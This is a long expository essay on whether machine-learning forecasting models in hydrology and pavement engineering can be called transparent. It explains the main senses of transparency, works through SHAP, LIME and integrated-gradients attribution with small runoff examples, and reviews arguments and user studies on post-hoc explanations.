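# Can a black-box forecasting model be called transparent? Feature attribution and mechanistic understanding in engineering decisions

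## What is being asked when a forecasting model is called transparent

A forecasting model is a rule, usually a computer program, that uses measurements available now to estimate something nobody has observed yet, such as next summer's flow in a river or the roughness of a road in five years. Engineers used to build most of these models from physical equations or simple statistics. Many now use machine learning, which fits a flexible formula to past records, and the fitted formula is often too large for anyone to follow. Researchers have responded with methods that assign each input a share of the forecast, and engineering papers that use these methods often call the model transparent, interpretable or explainable. Those words have several meanings, and a model can satisfy one but not the others.

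The demand for transparency comes largely from people who have to act on forecasts. The Natural Resources Conservation Service, a US federal agency, measures mountain snow at a large network of stations in the western United States and predicts spring and summer river runoff. The agriculture department's article *New River Forecast Model Integrates Artificial Intelligence for Better Water Management* says that farmers, ranchers, foresters and water managers depend on these predictions in a drought. In *Practical Glass-Box Machine Learning for Seasonal Water Supply Forecasting*, Fleming, Vesselinov and Goodbody (2022) treat a defensible "storyline" built on accepted hydrology as a key requirement for such forecasts. Flood warnings raise a similar need, and *Context-Aware Concept Distillation for Trustworthy Flood Prediction* (2026) describes a method meant to let authorities check a prediction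 against hydrological knowledge before they alert the public.

Suppose an engineer at an irrigation district has to tell growers that their water allocation will fall by a third. The forecast behind the cut came from a neural network, and the engineer's only explanation of it is a bar chart. The chart shows that low snowpack lowered the forecast by a large amount, a dry autumn lowered it further, and temperature made little difference. One grower asks how the program calculated the forecast from those readings. Another asks whether the dry soil will really absorb that much of the snowmelt. A board member asks for the data and the record of past forecasts. The chart was not designed to answer any of these questions, though it may seem to answer the first two.

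Such a chart shows a feature attribution, a set of numbers that divides one prediction among the model's inputs. SHAP, the best-known family of attribution methods, adapts a rule from game theory for dividing a total among contributors.

### Why a model with nothing hidden can still be a black box

Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, define a model as a fixed function that produces a prediction from an input, given a set of parameters. A very simple runoff model might read

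runoff = a + b × snow + c × autumn rain

where a, b and c are the parameters. Training is the procedure that sets them. A computer adjusts the three numbers until the formula's outputs come as close as possible to the flows on record, then holds them fixed and applies the formula to new readings. The usual criterion is the size of the error. Nothing in it requires a parameter to correspond to anything in the river basin.

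A neural network has the same general form with many more parameters. It passes the inputs through layers of simple units, each of which computes a weighted sum of the values it receives and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result. A tree ensemble, such as a random forest, instead combines the results of many decision trees. Each tree puts a case through a series of yes-or-no tests (is the snowpack below a certain depth?) that lead to a number at the end of a branch.

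Even a small forecasting model can have thousands of parameters. In *A Responsible Artificial Intelligence Framework for Groundwater Modeling*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) forecast groundwater levels in China's Heihe River Basin from records of pumping, recharge, temperature and precipitation. One of their models is an LSTM, a network that carries a memory from each time step to the next. For one well, they used a single layer of 32 memory units, which is tiny by current standards. The published equations still imply nearly five thousand parameters, and each forecast uses them sixty times, once for every step in the window of past data.

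An engineer could print out all of those parameters, but the printout would explain little. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel grants that a person with the inputs and weights could trace every unit's response and predict the output of a smaller network. That person would still not know why the network gave this answer, or how much each unit contributed to it. For long programs even the tracing is impractical, since checking every step could take more than a lifetime. A model is therefore a black box when a person cannot follow how it gets from inputs to output, even with full access to its code and parameters.

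Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity: corporate or state secrecy, readers' lack of technical training, and the scale and character of machine-learning algorithms. Publishing a model and educating its readers resolve the first two, but do not make five thousand interacting parameters intelligible.

There is no sharp line between black-box and transparent models. Gambhir and colleagues take it as an axiom that learned models differ from classical scientific models only in size, which would make "black box" a matter of degree.

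### What "transparent" can mean

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that papers kept claiming interpretability without defining it. He treated transparency as the opposite of being a black box and distinguished three ideas within it.

*Simulatability*, the strictest sense of transparency, requires that a person can work through every calculation from the inputs and parameters to the prediction in reasonable time. The three-term runoff formula meets this standard. The groundwater network does not, and neither does a linear formula with thousands of terms or a very deep decision tree. Lipton concluded that no type of model is interpretable by nature, and that a compact neural network might be more transparent than an unwieldy set of rules.

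*Decomposability* requires each input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive meaning. In the runoff formula, b is the extra runoff that goes with one more unit of snow. Lipton warned against relying too heavily on such interpretations. In his example, the association between vaccination and flu risk can switch from positive to negative depending on whether the model also includes old age or weak immunity. A snow coefficient can similarly change when a modeller adds a second, closely correlated station.

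*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will arrive at a unique solution, but they have no comparable guarantee for deep networks. This kind of transparency matters to an agency that plans to retrain its model every year, but a grower learns nothing from it about this year's forecast. The term's meaning has also shifted. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) keeps Lipton's three headings but applies "algorithmic transparency" to models whose mathematical steps from input to output can be examined, which is a property of the finished model.

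Lipton treated post-hoc explanation as a separate category. Post-hoc methods, such as SHAP, explain a model after training, without changing it. Lipton thought their explanations could be useful without showing how the model works, much as people give reasons for their decisions without describing what happened in their brains. He also thought they could mislead, and he wanted anyone who offered one to state its objective and give evidence that the explanation meets it.

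Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency, based on the layers of a computer system. *Functional transparency* is knowledge of which algorithm the whole system carries out. *Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code implements that algorithm. *Run transparency* is knowledge of what happened on a particular run, with its hardware and input data. Each can exist without the others. For instance, cosmologists used two standard software packages for years before a comparison of their results exposed coding errors, and cosmic rays can corrupt the memory of balloon-borne telescopes whose programs contain no mistakes. Run transparency is probably the most familiar kind to water forecasters. Reading the code will not reveal, for example, that a frozen sensor is sending the same snow depth every morning.

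Creel and Lipton would classify the engineer's chart differently. Creel discusses LIME, a post-hoc method that fits a simple linear formula to a black-box model's behaviour around a single case. Applied to a medical model, it might give a doctor the three or four symptoms that counted most towards a diagnosis of flu. Creel accepts that the original model never builds such a formula and that LIME reveals nothing about the model's structure or its run, but she still counts the list as a partial form of functional transparency, confined to that one decision. Under Lipton's scheme, the same list is useful information about a model that remains opaque. Part of the dispute over charts like the engineer's is therefore about how to define "transparent".

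When public agencies ask whether a model is transparent, they often mean whether outsiders can obtain its data, code and test results. *Deep learning-based pavement performance modeling using multiple distress indicators* (2026) relies on road-condition and maintenance records that a non-disclosure agreement with the Texas transportation department keeps from the public. An outside engineer therefore cannot repeat the work on the same data, however clear the model might be. A neural network can also remain a black box even when all its files are public.

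In *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, Greif points to another ambiguity. Some writers treat transparency as a property of a system, while others use the word to describe what a person can know. In the second sense, a model may be transparent to the hydrologist who built it but opaque to the growers.

### How engineering papers use the word

These meanings are easily confused in practice. Peng, Gao and colleagues (2025) studied twenty years of Texas road records in *Evaluating Pavement Deterioration Rates Due to Flooding Events Using Explainable AI*. They write that deep networks and tree ensembles "often lack transparency", and that SHAP and LIME provide "transparent insights into the contributions of key variables". The claim about SHAP and LIME is modest, because it describes only the insights as transparent and the models remain as opaque as before.

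Chen and colleagues' definition of transparency requires a human-understandable presentation of a model's internal logic and full records of how the developers built it, so it combines readability with openness. Their evidence on the internal logic consists of SHAP values for 200 randomly chosen samples. Pumping and recharge were the largest outside influences and weather mattered less, as a hydrologist could have predicted for an arid basin without a model. From this they conclude that both of their networks capture the "physical mechanisms" and that one of them, a Transformer, better meets "the transparency requirement for high-risk water management". Comparing the results with known hydrology is a sensible check, because a strange result would have been a warning, but the agreement does not show either network's internal logic.

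Attributions also don't show whether a model performs well, because SHAP can divide up a weak model's outputs as exactly as a strong one's. *AquaSense-ICS* (2026), a study of attack detection in water-quality monitoring, chose a random forest for closer analysis partly because of its "high interpretability through feature importance and SHAP analysis". The forest's main classification score, 0.465, equalled that of a predictor that always gives the same answer. It did somewhat better at ranking attacks of a kind absent from its training data, scoring 0.64 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

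### Two meanings of "mechanism"

Chen and colleagues use "physical mechanisms" to mean processes in an aquifer, whereas a machine-learning researcher who asks for a model's mechanism usually means the computation inside the model. The two meanings are easy to confuse because both fields use "mechanistic" as praise.

The *model mechanism* is the series of internal steps by which a model computes its output. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" to Chris Olah, who introduced it in 2020 to distinguish the study of circuits (groups of connected units inside a network) from attribution methods, which highlight important parts of the input. In the narrow technical sense, a mechanistic explanation must give a causal account of what happens at intermediate stages of the network. This excludes methods that only compare inputs with outputs,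 such as SHAP in its general form, which varies the inputs and records the change in the output. Saphra and Wiegreffe also found much looser uses, the broadest of which covers all research on interpreting AI models. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses a strict definition, under which an explanation must be causal, falsifiable and about the model itself.

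The *physical mechanism* is the process in the world that produces the quantity being forecast. Road engineers have this in mind when they call a design method mechanistic. A mechanistic approach, according to the reference site Pavement Interactive, explains phenomena "only by reference to physical causes". In pavement design, those causes are loads and material properties, which produce stresses, strains and deflections in the pavement. The usual method in practice is a hybrid. The University of California Pavement Research Center's *Background Discussion of Mechanistic-Empirical Approach and CalME Models* describes a method that calculates the pavement's physical response to a load, then uses empirical relationships to predict performance from that response.

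A person can fully understand a model's mechanism and still not know whether the world works that way. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan illustrates this with Thomas Schelling's model of residential segregation, which uses a checkerboard and two kinds of coin. A coin moves to the nearest empty square if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind, and the moves continue until every coin stays put, leaving the board segregated. Anyone can follow each step, but when Schelling introduced the model there was no evidence that such preferences caused segregation in actual cities, and only limited support emerged years later. Sullivan calls this lack of evidence connecting a model to what it represents "link uncertainty".

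The opposite case is common in physics, where researchers train a network to imitate a slow simulation and get its answers faster. They know the physical mechanism because they wrote it into the simulation's equations, but they may not know how the network reaches its answers. Gambhir and colleagues accept black-box models for this purpose as long as someone tests where the imitation holds and where it fails. They add that nobody can relate a model to scientific knowledge without first understanding some of its behaviour, even if only by probing it from outside.

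### Four positions and two questions of fact

People who disagree about whether to call a forecasting model transparent may be disagreeing about several things at once. Most hold some version of one of four positions.

- An explanation is enough if it gives a particular user what a particular task requires, even when much of the model stays opaque.
- Only a readable model, one whose own structure shows a person how the inputs produce the output, is transparent, a view that Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, defends under the name "inherently interpretable".
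- Transparency requires knowledge of the mechanism, and an attribution does not supply it.
- Tested reliability matters more than transparency, so a good record can justify the use of a model that nobody understands.

This disagreement is partly about values and words, but it also involves two factual questions. The first is whether attributions correctly describe what the model computes. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every attribution method relies on assumptions, so every chart depends on choices its readers rarely see. If those choices can change the ranking of the inputs, the engineer's chart may misdescribe the network it came from. That would weaken the case for purpose-built explanations and strengthen Rudin's.

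The other question is whether attributions show what drives the outcome in the world. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) notes that the literature often doesn't clearly distinguish explaining a model from explaining a phenomenon. Sullivan (2022), in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, similarly separates the internal opacity problem, which concerns how the model works, from the external one, which concerns how well anyone has validated the model against the world. Someone who relies on tested reliability can accept a model even if the answer to both questions is no, at least while conditions stay close to those of the tests. If the answer to both is yes, that still may not satisfy someone who demands the mechanism, because a correct list of influences leaves out the steps between them and the result.

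An attribution can also correctly show what the network relies on without showing where the water comes from. Suppose the district's water comes mostly from a high valley with no snow station, and the network relies on a station in the next valley, where snowfall usually rises and falls with that in the high valley. A chart that gives this station the largest bar is correct about the network, but a grower who concludes from it that the neighbouring valley's snow fills the canal would be wrong.

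## How feature attribution divides a forecast among its inputs

Each bar in the engineer's chart shows one input's share of the difference between the network's forecast for this year and a reference forecast, such as the one for an average year. For a simple formula, the engineer can work out the shares by hand. In the three-term runoff formula, snow's share is its coefficient times the gap between this year's snow and average snow. Rain's share is calculated the same way, and the two add up to the whole difference.

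That calculation stops working when the effect of one input depends on another. Suppose a deep snowpack produces extra runoff only if the ground is already wet. If we start from an average year and add the snow and the wet ground one at a time, the first change has no effect and the second appears to produce all the extra runoff, whichever order we use. Neural networks and tree ensembles can contain many such interactions, so an attribution method needs a rule for dividing their effects among the inputs.

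### Shapley's rule for sharing a total

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed the rule that SHAP adapts, for games in which players gain by working together. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. Suppose the owner knows the profit that any group of employees would produce. The owner imagines the employees arriving one at a time in a random order and notes how much the profit rises when a particular person arrives. That person's Shapley value is the average rise over all possible orders. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

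As a formula, the Shapley value of player i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the symbols have these meanings:

- n is the number of players.
- S is a group of players that does not include i, and |S| is its size. The sign Σ means that the sum runs over every such group, including the empty one.
- v(S) is what the group S earns without anyone else.
- v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) is the extra amount the group earns when i joins it.
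- The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6.

The fraction in the first bracket is the chance that the members of S, and no one else, arrive before i. Three employees can arrive in six orders. A given employee comes first in two of them, second after one colleague in one, second after the other colleague in one, and last in two. The weights are therefore 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3.

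Four conditions, or axioms, single out this formula:

- *Efficiency*: the shares add up to the total that all the players earn together.
- *Symmetry*: two players who add the same amount to every group receive equal shares.
- *Dummy*: a player who never adds anything receives nothing.
- *Linearity*: adding two games together, or multiplying a game by a constant, does the same to every player's share.

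Shapley needed only three, according to Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value*, because his version of efficiency also covered players who add nothing.

Sarpong and Commey outline why no other rule meets all four conditions. In a game that pays 1 if every member of some group T is present and 0 otherwise, players outside T never change the payment, so the dummy condition gives them nothing. The members of T are interchangeable, so symmetry and efficiency give them equal shares. Any game is a sum of such games, each with a suitable multiplier, so linearity fixes every player's share.

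The axioms apply to a given function v. In the company example, v is a fact about profits, but a forecasting model doesn't come with such a function, so someone has to construct one. Much of the argument about SHAP is about how to construct it.

### How SHAP applies the rule to a forecast

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations. SHAP treats the model's inputs as the players and v(S) as the forecast when only the inputs in S are known. Most models cannot run with an input left blank. The simplest solution is to fill the gaps with values from a baseline, a reference case such as an average year.

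Four small runoff models show how the calculation works. Let s be the winter's snow and p its total precipitation, both measured in standard deviations above the long-run average. All four models forecast a runoff of 100 in an average year and 120 in a snowy, wet year with s = p = 1. The attribution has to divide the extra 20 between snow and precipitation.

| Model | Average year | Only snow raised to 1 | Only precipitation raised to 1 | Both raised to 1 | Attribution to (s, p) |
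|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 100 + 20s | 100 | 120 | 100 | 120 | (20, 0) |
| B: 100 + 10s + 10p | 100 | 110 | 110 | 120 | (10, 10) |
| C: 100 + 20p | 100 | 100 | 120 | 120 | (0, 20) |
| D: 100 + 20sp | 100 | 100 | 100 | 120 | (10, 10) |

With two inputs there are two orders. In model A, snow adds 20 whether it comes first or last, and precipitation adds nothing. Model C is the reverse. In model B, each input adds 10 in either order. In model D, snow adds nothing if it comes first, because the formula multiplies it by an average precipitation of zero. It adds 20 if it comes last, so its average contribution is 10. The same holds for precipitation. Models B and D therefore receive the same attribution, (10, 10), although B adds the two inputs and D multiplies them.

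Lundberg and Lee justified SHAP by arguing that only Shapley values have three properties. *Local accuracy* requires the starting forecast plus all the shares to equal the actual forecast. *Missingness* requires an absent input to have a share of zero. *Consistency* requires that an input's share not fall if the model changes so that the input adds at least as much to every group as before.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, give a counterexample using a model that multiplies three inputs together. A method that always adds the inputs in the same order has all three properties, but gives almost all the credit to the last input. Putting symmetry back on the list repairs the argument. Their more serious objection is that the axioms fix one answer for each choice of v, and researchers have chosen v in many ways. In their view, the results differ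 so much that the uniqueness result becomes "meaningless". That is harsh, since the axioms do rule out arbitrary ways of sharing credit. But a description of a chart as showing Shapley values is incomplete unless it also says how v was chosen.

The values are also slow to compute, because the number of groups doubles with each extra input. A model with twenty inputs has more than a million groups. Kernel SHAP, a version that works with any model, estimates the values from a sample of groups. TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to calculate them exactly in a reasonable time.

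### LIME and integrated gradients

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes how LIME builds its linear substitute for a black box. LIME creates many altered versions of the case in question, runs the black box on each, and gives more weight to those closest to the original. It then fits the substitute to the results, balancing accuracy against simplicity. The substitute's coefficients are the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that a substitute can match the model closely around one case and still misrepresent it elsewhere.

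LIME's numbers do not always mean the same thing as SHAP's. Suppose a program fits a linear substitute to the raw values of s and p very close to s = p = 1. For model D, it would find a slope of about 20 for each input, because a small rise in either one is multiplied by 20 at that point. The slopes add up to 40, although the forecast is only 20 above that of an average year. They describe how the forecast would respond to small changes in the inputs, not why it exceeds that average. However, Lundberg and Lee proved that a linear fit of LIME's kind produces Shapley values if it describes each input only as present or absent and uses one particular set of weights.

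Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, moves all the inputs from the baseline to their actual values together, in a straight line. At each point it measures the model's gradient, the rate at which the output responds to each input. The share of input i is

(xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

where F is the model, x is the case, x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the case. The integral is the average gradient along the way, so the formula multiplies the change in each input by the model's average sensitivity to it. The shares add up to the difference between the two forecasts. Measuring the gradient only at the end of the line can miss an input's effect entirely. If a model's output rises with snow until the snowpack reaches a certain depth and then levels off, the gradient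 in a very snowy year is zero, even though snow raised the forecast.

For model D, the gradient with respect to snow rises steadily from 0 to 20 along the line, averaging 10, so integrated gradients also gives (10, 10). The two methods give different answers for a model whose output is the smaller of two inputs. With a zero baseline and inputs of 1 and 3, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input that limits the output, while the Shapley rule splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between these answers "somewhat subjective". Their original claim that integrated gradients is unique also needed correction, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives sets of axioms that do identify it uniquely. The method requires gradients, so it doesn't work for tree ensembles.

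### Choosing a baseline

An attribution divides the difference between a forecast and a baseline forecast among the inputs, so it depends on the baseline. If the irrigation engineer compares the snowy, wet year with a previous year that was just as snowy and wet, every model gives (0, 0) because there is no difference to divide. If the baseline is a year with high snow but average precipitation (s = 1, p = 0), model D gives (0, 20) instead of (10, 10), since only precipitation has changed. Sarpong and Commey use the same product of two inputs to argue that each answer is valid for its own baseline.

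Zero is a common baseline, but often an arbitrary one. In an example from Chen, Covert and colleagues, a model's output is 10 lower for men than for women. With a zero baseline, a man's sex gets no share of his prediction if the data code men as 0, but a share of −10 if they code men as 1, even though the model's predictions are the same. A river model that includes temperature has a similar problem, because zero is a different temperature in Celsius than in Fahrenheit. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) observes that tabular data rarely have a neutral reference point, and that switching between zero, the mean and the median can fundamentally change an attribution.

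Some baselines are also physically impossible. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which deals with models of physical fields such as heat and flow through porous ground, advises against a baseline of zero for quantities that cannot be zero, such as permeability and density. It also recommends publishing the baseline with every attribution, which an engineering paper could do in one sentence.

Many analysts avoid picking one baseline by averaging over a background dataset, such as all the years on record. The chart then starts from the model's average forecast, which may differ from its forecast for an average year. For models A, B and C, both are 100. Suppose, however, that snow and precipitation were equal in every year on record, in standard units. Their product would be positive in dry years as well as wet ones and would average 1, so model D's average forecast would be 120. Its forecast for the snowy,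 wet year is also 120, so its attribution would fall from (10, 10) to (0, 0).

The background data also determine what the chart compares the forecast with. A water manager could compare this year with all years or only with drought years, and either might be useful. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) notes that repeated runs with different background samples can explain the same model's prediction differently, even when the prediction itself is unchanged. An analyst who draws a small random sample may therefore change the comparison without meaning to.

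### Filling in a missing input

An analyst with a background dataset must also choose which records can supply the missing values. Suppose a group contains precipitation but not snow. Under *independent* treatment, the analyst draws the snow value from the whole record, regardless of this year's precipitation. Under *conditional* treatment, the analyst draws it only from years whose precipitation matched this year's. Independent treatment is also called "marginal" or "interventional", and some papers call conditional treatment "observational". The two give the same result when the inputs are statistically independent, but snow and precipitation usually rise and fall together.

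In the extreme case where s equalled p in every year on record, models A, B and C all reduce to 100 + 20s, so they fit the record identically. Model A doesn't use precipitation. If we treat the inputs as independent, fixing p at 1 still lets snow vary over the whole record, so A's average forecast stays at 100. Precipitation therefore adds nothing, and the attribution is (20, 0).

The conditional method averages A's forecasts over only the years in which p = 1. In all of those years s = 1 as well, so the average is already 120. Precipitation therefore adds 20 if it comes first and nothing if it comes last, which averages to 10. Snow also receives 10. Models B and C produce the same forecasts as A for every year on record, so the conditional method gives all three models (10, 10).

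Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, used an example with the same structure to argue against conditional treatment. Their model returns the first of two inputs that always match, yet the conditional method also credits the second. They pointed out that a program's inputs are separate numbers, so someone can change the precipitation figure and leave the snow figure alone, regardless of the actual weather. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP conditionally and used independent treatment as a shortcut, but Janzing and colleagues thought independent treatment should have been the definition.

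In the same year, *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) accepted the definition but tried to improve on the shortcut. It warned that assuming independence could produce badly wrong explanations even for a linear model. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) concludes that nobody should use the conditional method when inputs are correlated, but *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice of method as a source of controversy.

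Both treatments have practical drawbacks. Independent treatment runs the model on combinations that may never occur, such as a very deep snowpack after a winter with hardly any precipitation. If the model is a neural network, the attribution then includes outputs that may be close to meaningless, because nothing in the training data constrained them. Conditional treatment requires past cases that match the present one, and a few decades of river records may not contain two years with exactly the same snow reading. Sundararajan and Najmi showed that if every reading in a case is unique, the most direct version of the conditional method gives every input an equal share. An analyst can accept looser matches or train another model to estimate the missing values, but the chart then depends on those choices too.

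Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the right way to treat the inputs depends on what the user wants to learn. They trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's inputs by attribution, and reset the inputs to their average values in that order. The predicted risk fell much faster when the ranking came from attributions that treated the inputs as independent. That ranking is more useful to an applicant who wants to know what would change the bank's decision, because it credits only inputs that the model uses.

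They then simulated how patients' cells respond to a drug, using real measurements of 1,000 genes and making 40 of them determine the response. This time the conditional method ranked more of the 40 genes near the top. The model had tended to pick one gene from each correlated group, and the conditional method spread the credit to others in the group. That was useful for a biologist deciding which genes to test next.

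Conditional treatment can give a share to an input that the model never receives. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a debate over whether such indirect influence should count. One argument for counting it is that a lender might remove sex from a model and still use other inputs that reveal it. In *Explainability in machine learning*, a post on a Bank of England staff blog, Cickovic and Serafino recall the Apple Card case of 2019, in which women appeared to receive lower credit limits than men with similar profiles although sex was not an explicit input. Independent treatment would give sex a share of exactly zero in such a model, which would be correct about the formula but could easily mislead a regulator.

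Matching the treatment to the purpose seems the most sensible answer to the dispute. In the irrigation district, the grower who asks how the program calculated the forecast needs independent treatment. A hydrologist who wants to know which readings carry information about the forecast may prefer conditional treatment. Both have to know which treatment was used, and the label "SHAP" doesn't identify it, since TreeSHAP alone has a version for each.

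### What the four models forecast in other years

In a warm, wet winter, much of the precipitation falls as rain, so snow is well below average and precipitation well above it, say s = −1 and p = 1. If s and p were always equal in the past, the record contains no such year.

| Model | Snowy, wet year (s = p = 1) | Dry year (s = p = −1) | Warm, wet winter (s = −1, p = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 100 + 20s | 120 | 80 | 80 |
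| B: 100 + 10s + 10p | 120 | 80 | 100 |
| C: 100 + 20p | 120 | 80 | 120 |
| D: 100 + 20sp | 120 | 120 | 80 |

Different models can receive equal attributions. Against an average-year baseline, B and D both receive (10, 10) in the snowy, wet year, but D forecasts high runoff in a drought. Conditional treatment makes A, B and C look alike too. In the warm, wet winter, a district that relied on C would expect 50% more water than one that relied on A, and neither could have predicted this difference from its chart for the snowy, wet year.

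Equally accurate models can also receive different attributions. A, B and C make the same errors on the record, so no test on those data can distinguish them, but their attributions relative to the average-year baseline are (20, 0) for A, (10, 10) for B and (0, 20) for C. Engineers using A and C would each describe their own model correctly, yet the first would tell the growers that snow accounted for all of the extra runoff and the second that it accounted for none.

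## The view that an explanation suited to its purpose is enough

The irrigation engineer can claim that the bar chart gives a particular person enough information for a particular job, without claiming that it reproduces the network's calculation. On this view, whether a forecast is interpretable depends on who needs to interpret it and why. The same chart could be enough for a hydrologist looking for faulty snow sensors but useless to a grower who wants to know how much meltwater the dry soil will absorb.

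Philosophers have argued that an explanation can be useful even if it is incomplete or partly false. Researchers have run many experiments to test whether current explanations help the people who use them.

### Explanations that do not copy the model

One of the most direct defences of post-hoc explanation comes from medicine, where doctors who use a black-box model to read scans have much the same problem as the engineer. Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, respond to critics who say that such explanations only approximate a model's reasoning. Babic and colleagues, for example, called them "fool's gold" for giving users a false sense of understanding. Hatherley and colleagues accept that the explanations are approximations but deny that this makes them worthless. Like Lipton, they compare the explanations with the reasons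 people give for their own decisions, and they add that people rely on a doctor's reasons anyway.

They expect three main benefits. The first, which they call functional understanding, includes the ability to predict how a model's output will change when its inputs change. They cite an experiment by Wang and Yin (2021) in which explanations improved this ability. A hydrologist who knows that the runoff forecast drops sharply whenever one station's reading drops can double-check that station without knowing anything about the network's memory units.

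Another benefit is accuracy, since a doctor with an explanation may make better use of the model's advice. The last benefit is justification. An attribution alone can't show that a forecast is right, but Hatherley and colleagues think it can help justify a decision when it comes with information about who built the model, what data they used, how reliable it has been and where it tends to fail. The irrigation district's board member asked for this kind of information. But if the board accepts the forecast because past forecasts were close, the chart has added little to the justification.

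The comparison with doctors also has limits. Colleagues can ask a doctor follow-up questions, and a hospital has other evidence about the doctor, such as training and past results. If human explanations often mislead too, that is a reason to check explanations from both people and models. Hatherley and colleagues do recommend checks, and reject the idea that any single method could be a "silver bullet" for the black-box problem.

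Other philosophers set similar limits. Oh (2024) argues in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* that scientists can gain knowledge by interpreting an opaque model, provided that empirical validation constrains the interpretation. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) distinguishes understanding how things in a domain are connected from understanding why they happen. It concludes that, under certain conditions, post-hoc explanations can give people the first kind of understanding of a model but not the second.

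### Idealised models and imperfect methods

The ideal gas law treats the molecules of a gas as if they took up almost no space and did not attract one another. No real gas fits this description, but the law predicts pressure well under many ordinary conditions, and students who learn it understand gases better.

Some philosophers defend LIME in the same way. LIME describes a network as a linear formula near one case, although the network is not really linear there. The simplification can still help, because a person can understand a short formula but not a whole network. It can also mark some inputs as unimportant by setting their influence to zero, and separate the pattern the user cares about, such as the effect of slightly less snow, from the many other patterns in the network.

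Sullivan examined this defence in *SIDEs* (2024), short for "separating idealisation from deceptive explanations". Sullivan accepts that an explanation can be a successful idealisation, but says each method needs its own evaluation. In Sullivan's evaluation, the leading feature-importance methods fell short, as did counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the inputs that would have altered the output. Sullivan suggests remedies for both.

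Physicists know where the gas law fails. LIME's formula also works only within some range, but the bar chart doesn't show where that range ends. An engineer could find out by changing the inputs step by step and comparing the formula's output with the network's. The comparison with the gas law seems fair only after such a check, because without it the engineer can't tell whether the simplification is harmless or misleading.

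The statistician Christoph Molnar makes a more practical case in *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* (XAI means explainable AI). He criticises "explainability perfectionism", the demand that people stop using these methods until someone has defined exactly what they measure. He argues that almost any tool causes harm in some situation, so the sensible test is whether it does more good than harm overall.

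Molnar adds that SHAP values are far from arbitrary. In a linear regression, they match the shares an engineer would work out by hand. In an additive model, which sums a separate curve for each input, the SHAP values trace those curves. In Molnar's experience, different methods applied to the same model usually give results that fit together.

Linear and additive models are the easy cases, though, because an engineer can read them without SHAP. Molnar acknowledges that interactions, like the one in runoff model D, make SHAP values harder to interpret.

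Molnar also concedes that nobody can realistically measure the net benefit of these methods across all their uses, because that would require a representative sample of applications and a common measure of success. A single agency could more easily test one kind of chart, with its own staff, on one kind of decision.

### What the view requires

Anyone who calls a forecast interpretable in this sense should be able to name the user and the task, and should have evidence that the explanation helps that user with that task. Lipton set much the same condition for post-hoc explanations. A correct SHAP chart in an engineering paper does not meet this standard on its own.

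An explanation can help in several ways, and a good result on one measure does not guarantee a good result on another. In the irrigation district, a researcher could measure at least five outcomes.

| Outcome | What the researcher would ask |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Does the engineer like the chart and find it clear? |
| Trust | Does the engineer feel confident in the forecast? |
| Predicting the model | Can the engineer say what the network would forecast with 10% less snow? |
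| Noticing errors | Does the engineer spot a forecast that is badly wrong? |
| Quality of decisions | Do the water allocations turn out to fit the river's actual flow? |

Satisfaction and trust are the easiest to measure, since a questionnaire is enough, but they are the least informative about whether growers will get the right amount of water.

### Satisfaction and trust

This kind of evidence can look favourable, as it does in a study at the car manufacturer BMW. Haas, Hegestweiler and colleagues (2024), in *Stakeholder-centric explanations for black-box decisions*, added SHAP explanations to a model that suggests how much the company should contribute to a customer's repair costs as a gesture of goodwill. They surveyed 23 people, including 11 who used the suggestions in their work. The typical respondent agreed that the explanation increased their trust, would help them finish faster,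 and would lead them to follow the model's suggestion.

The respondents' favourite design was a short text that ranked the inputs without giving each one's share. They preferred it to graphs that contained more information. The survey did not measure whether decisions improved, and Haas and colleagues warn that greater trust could lead staff to rely on the system too much.

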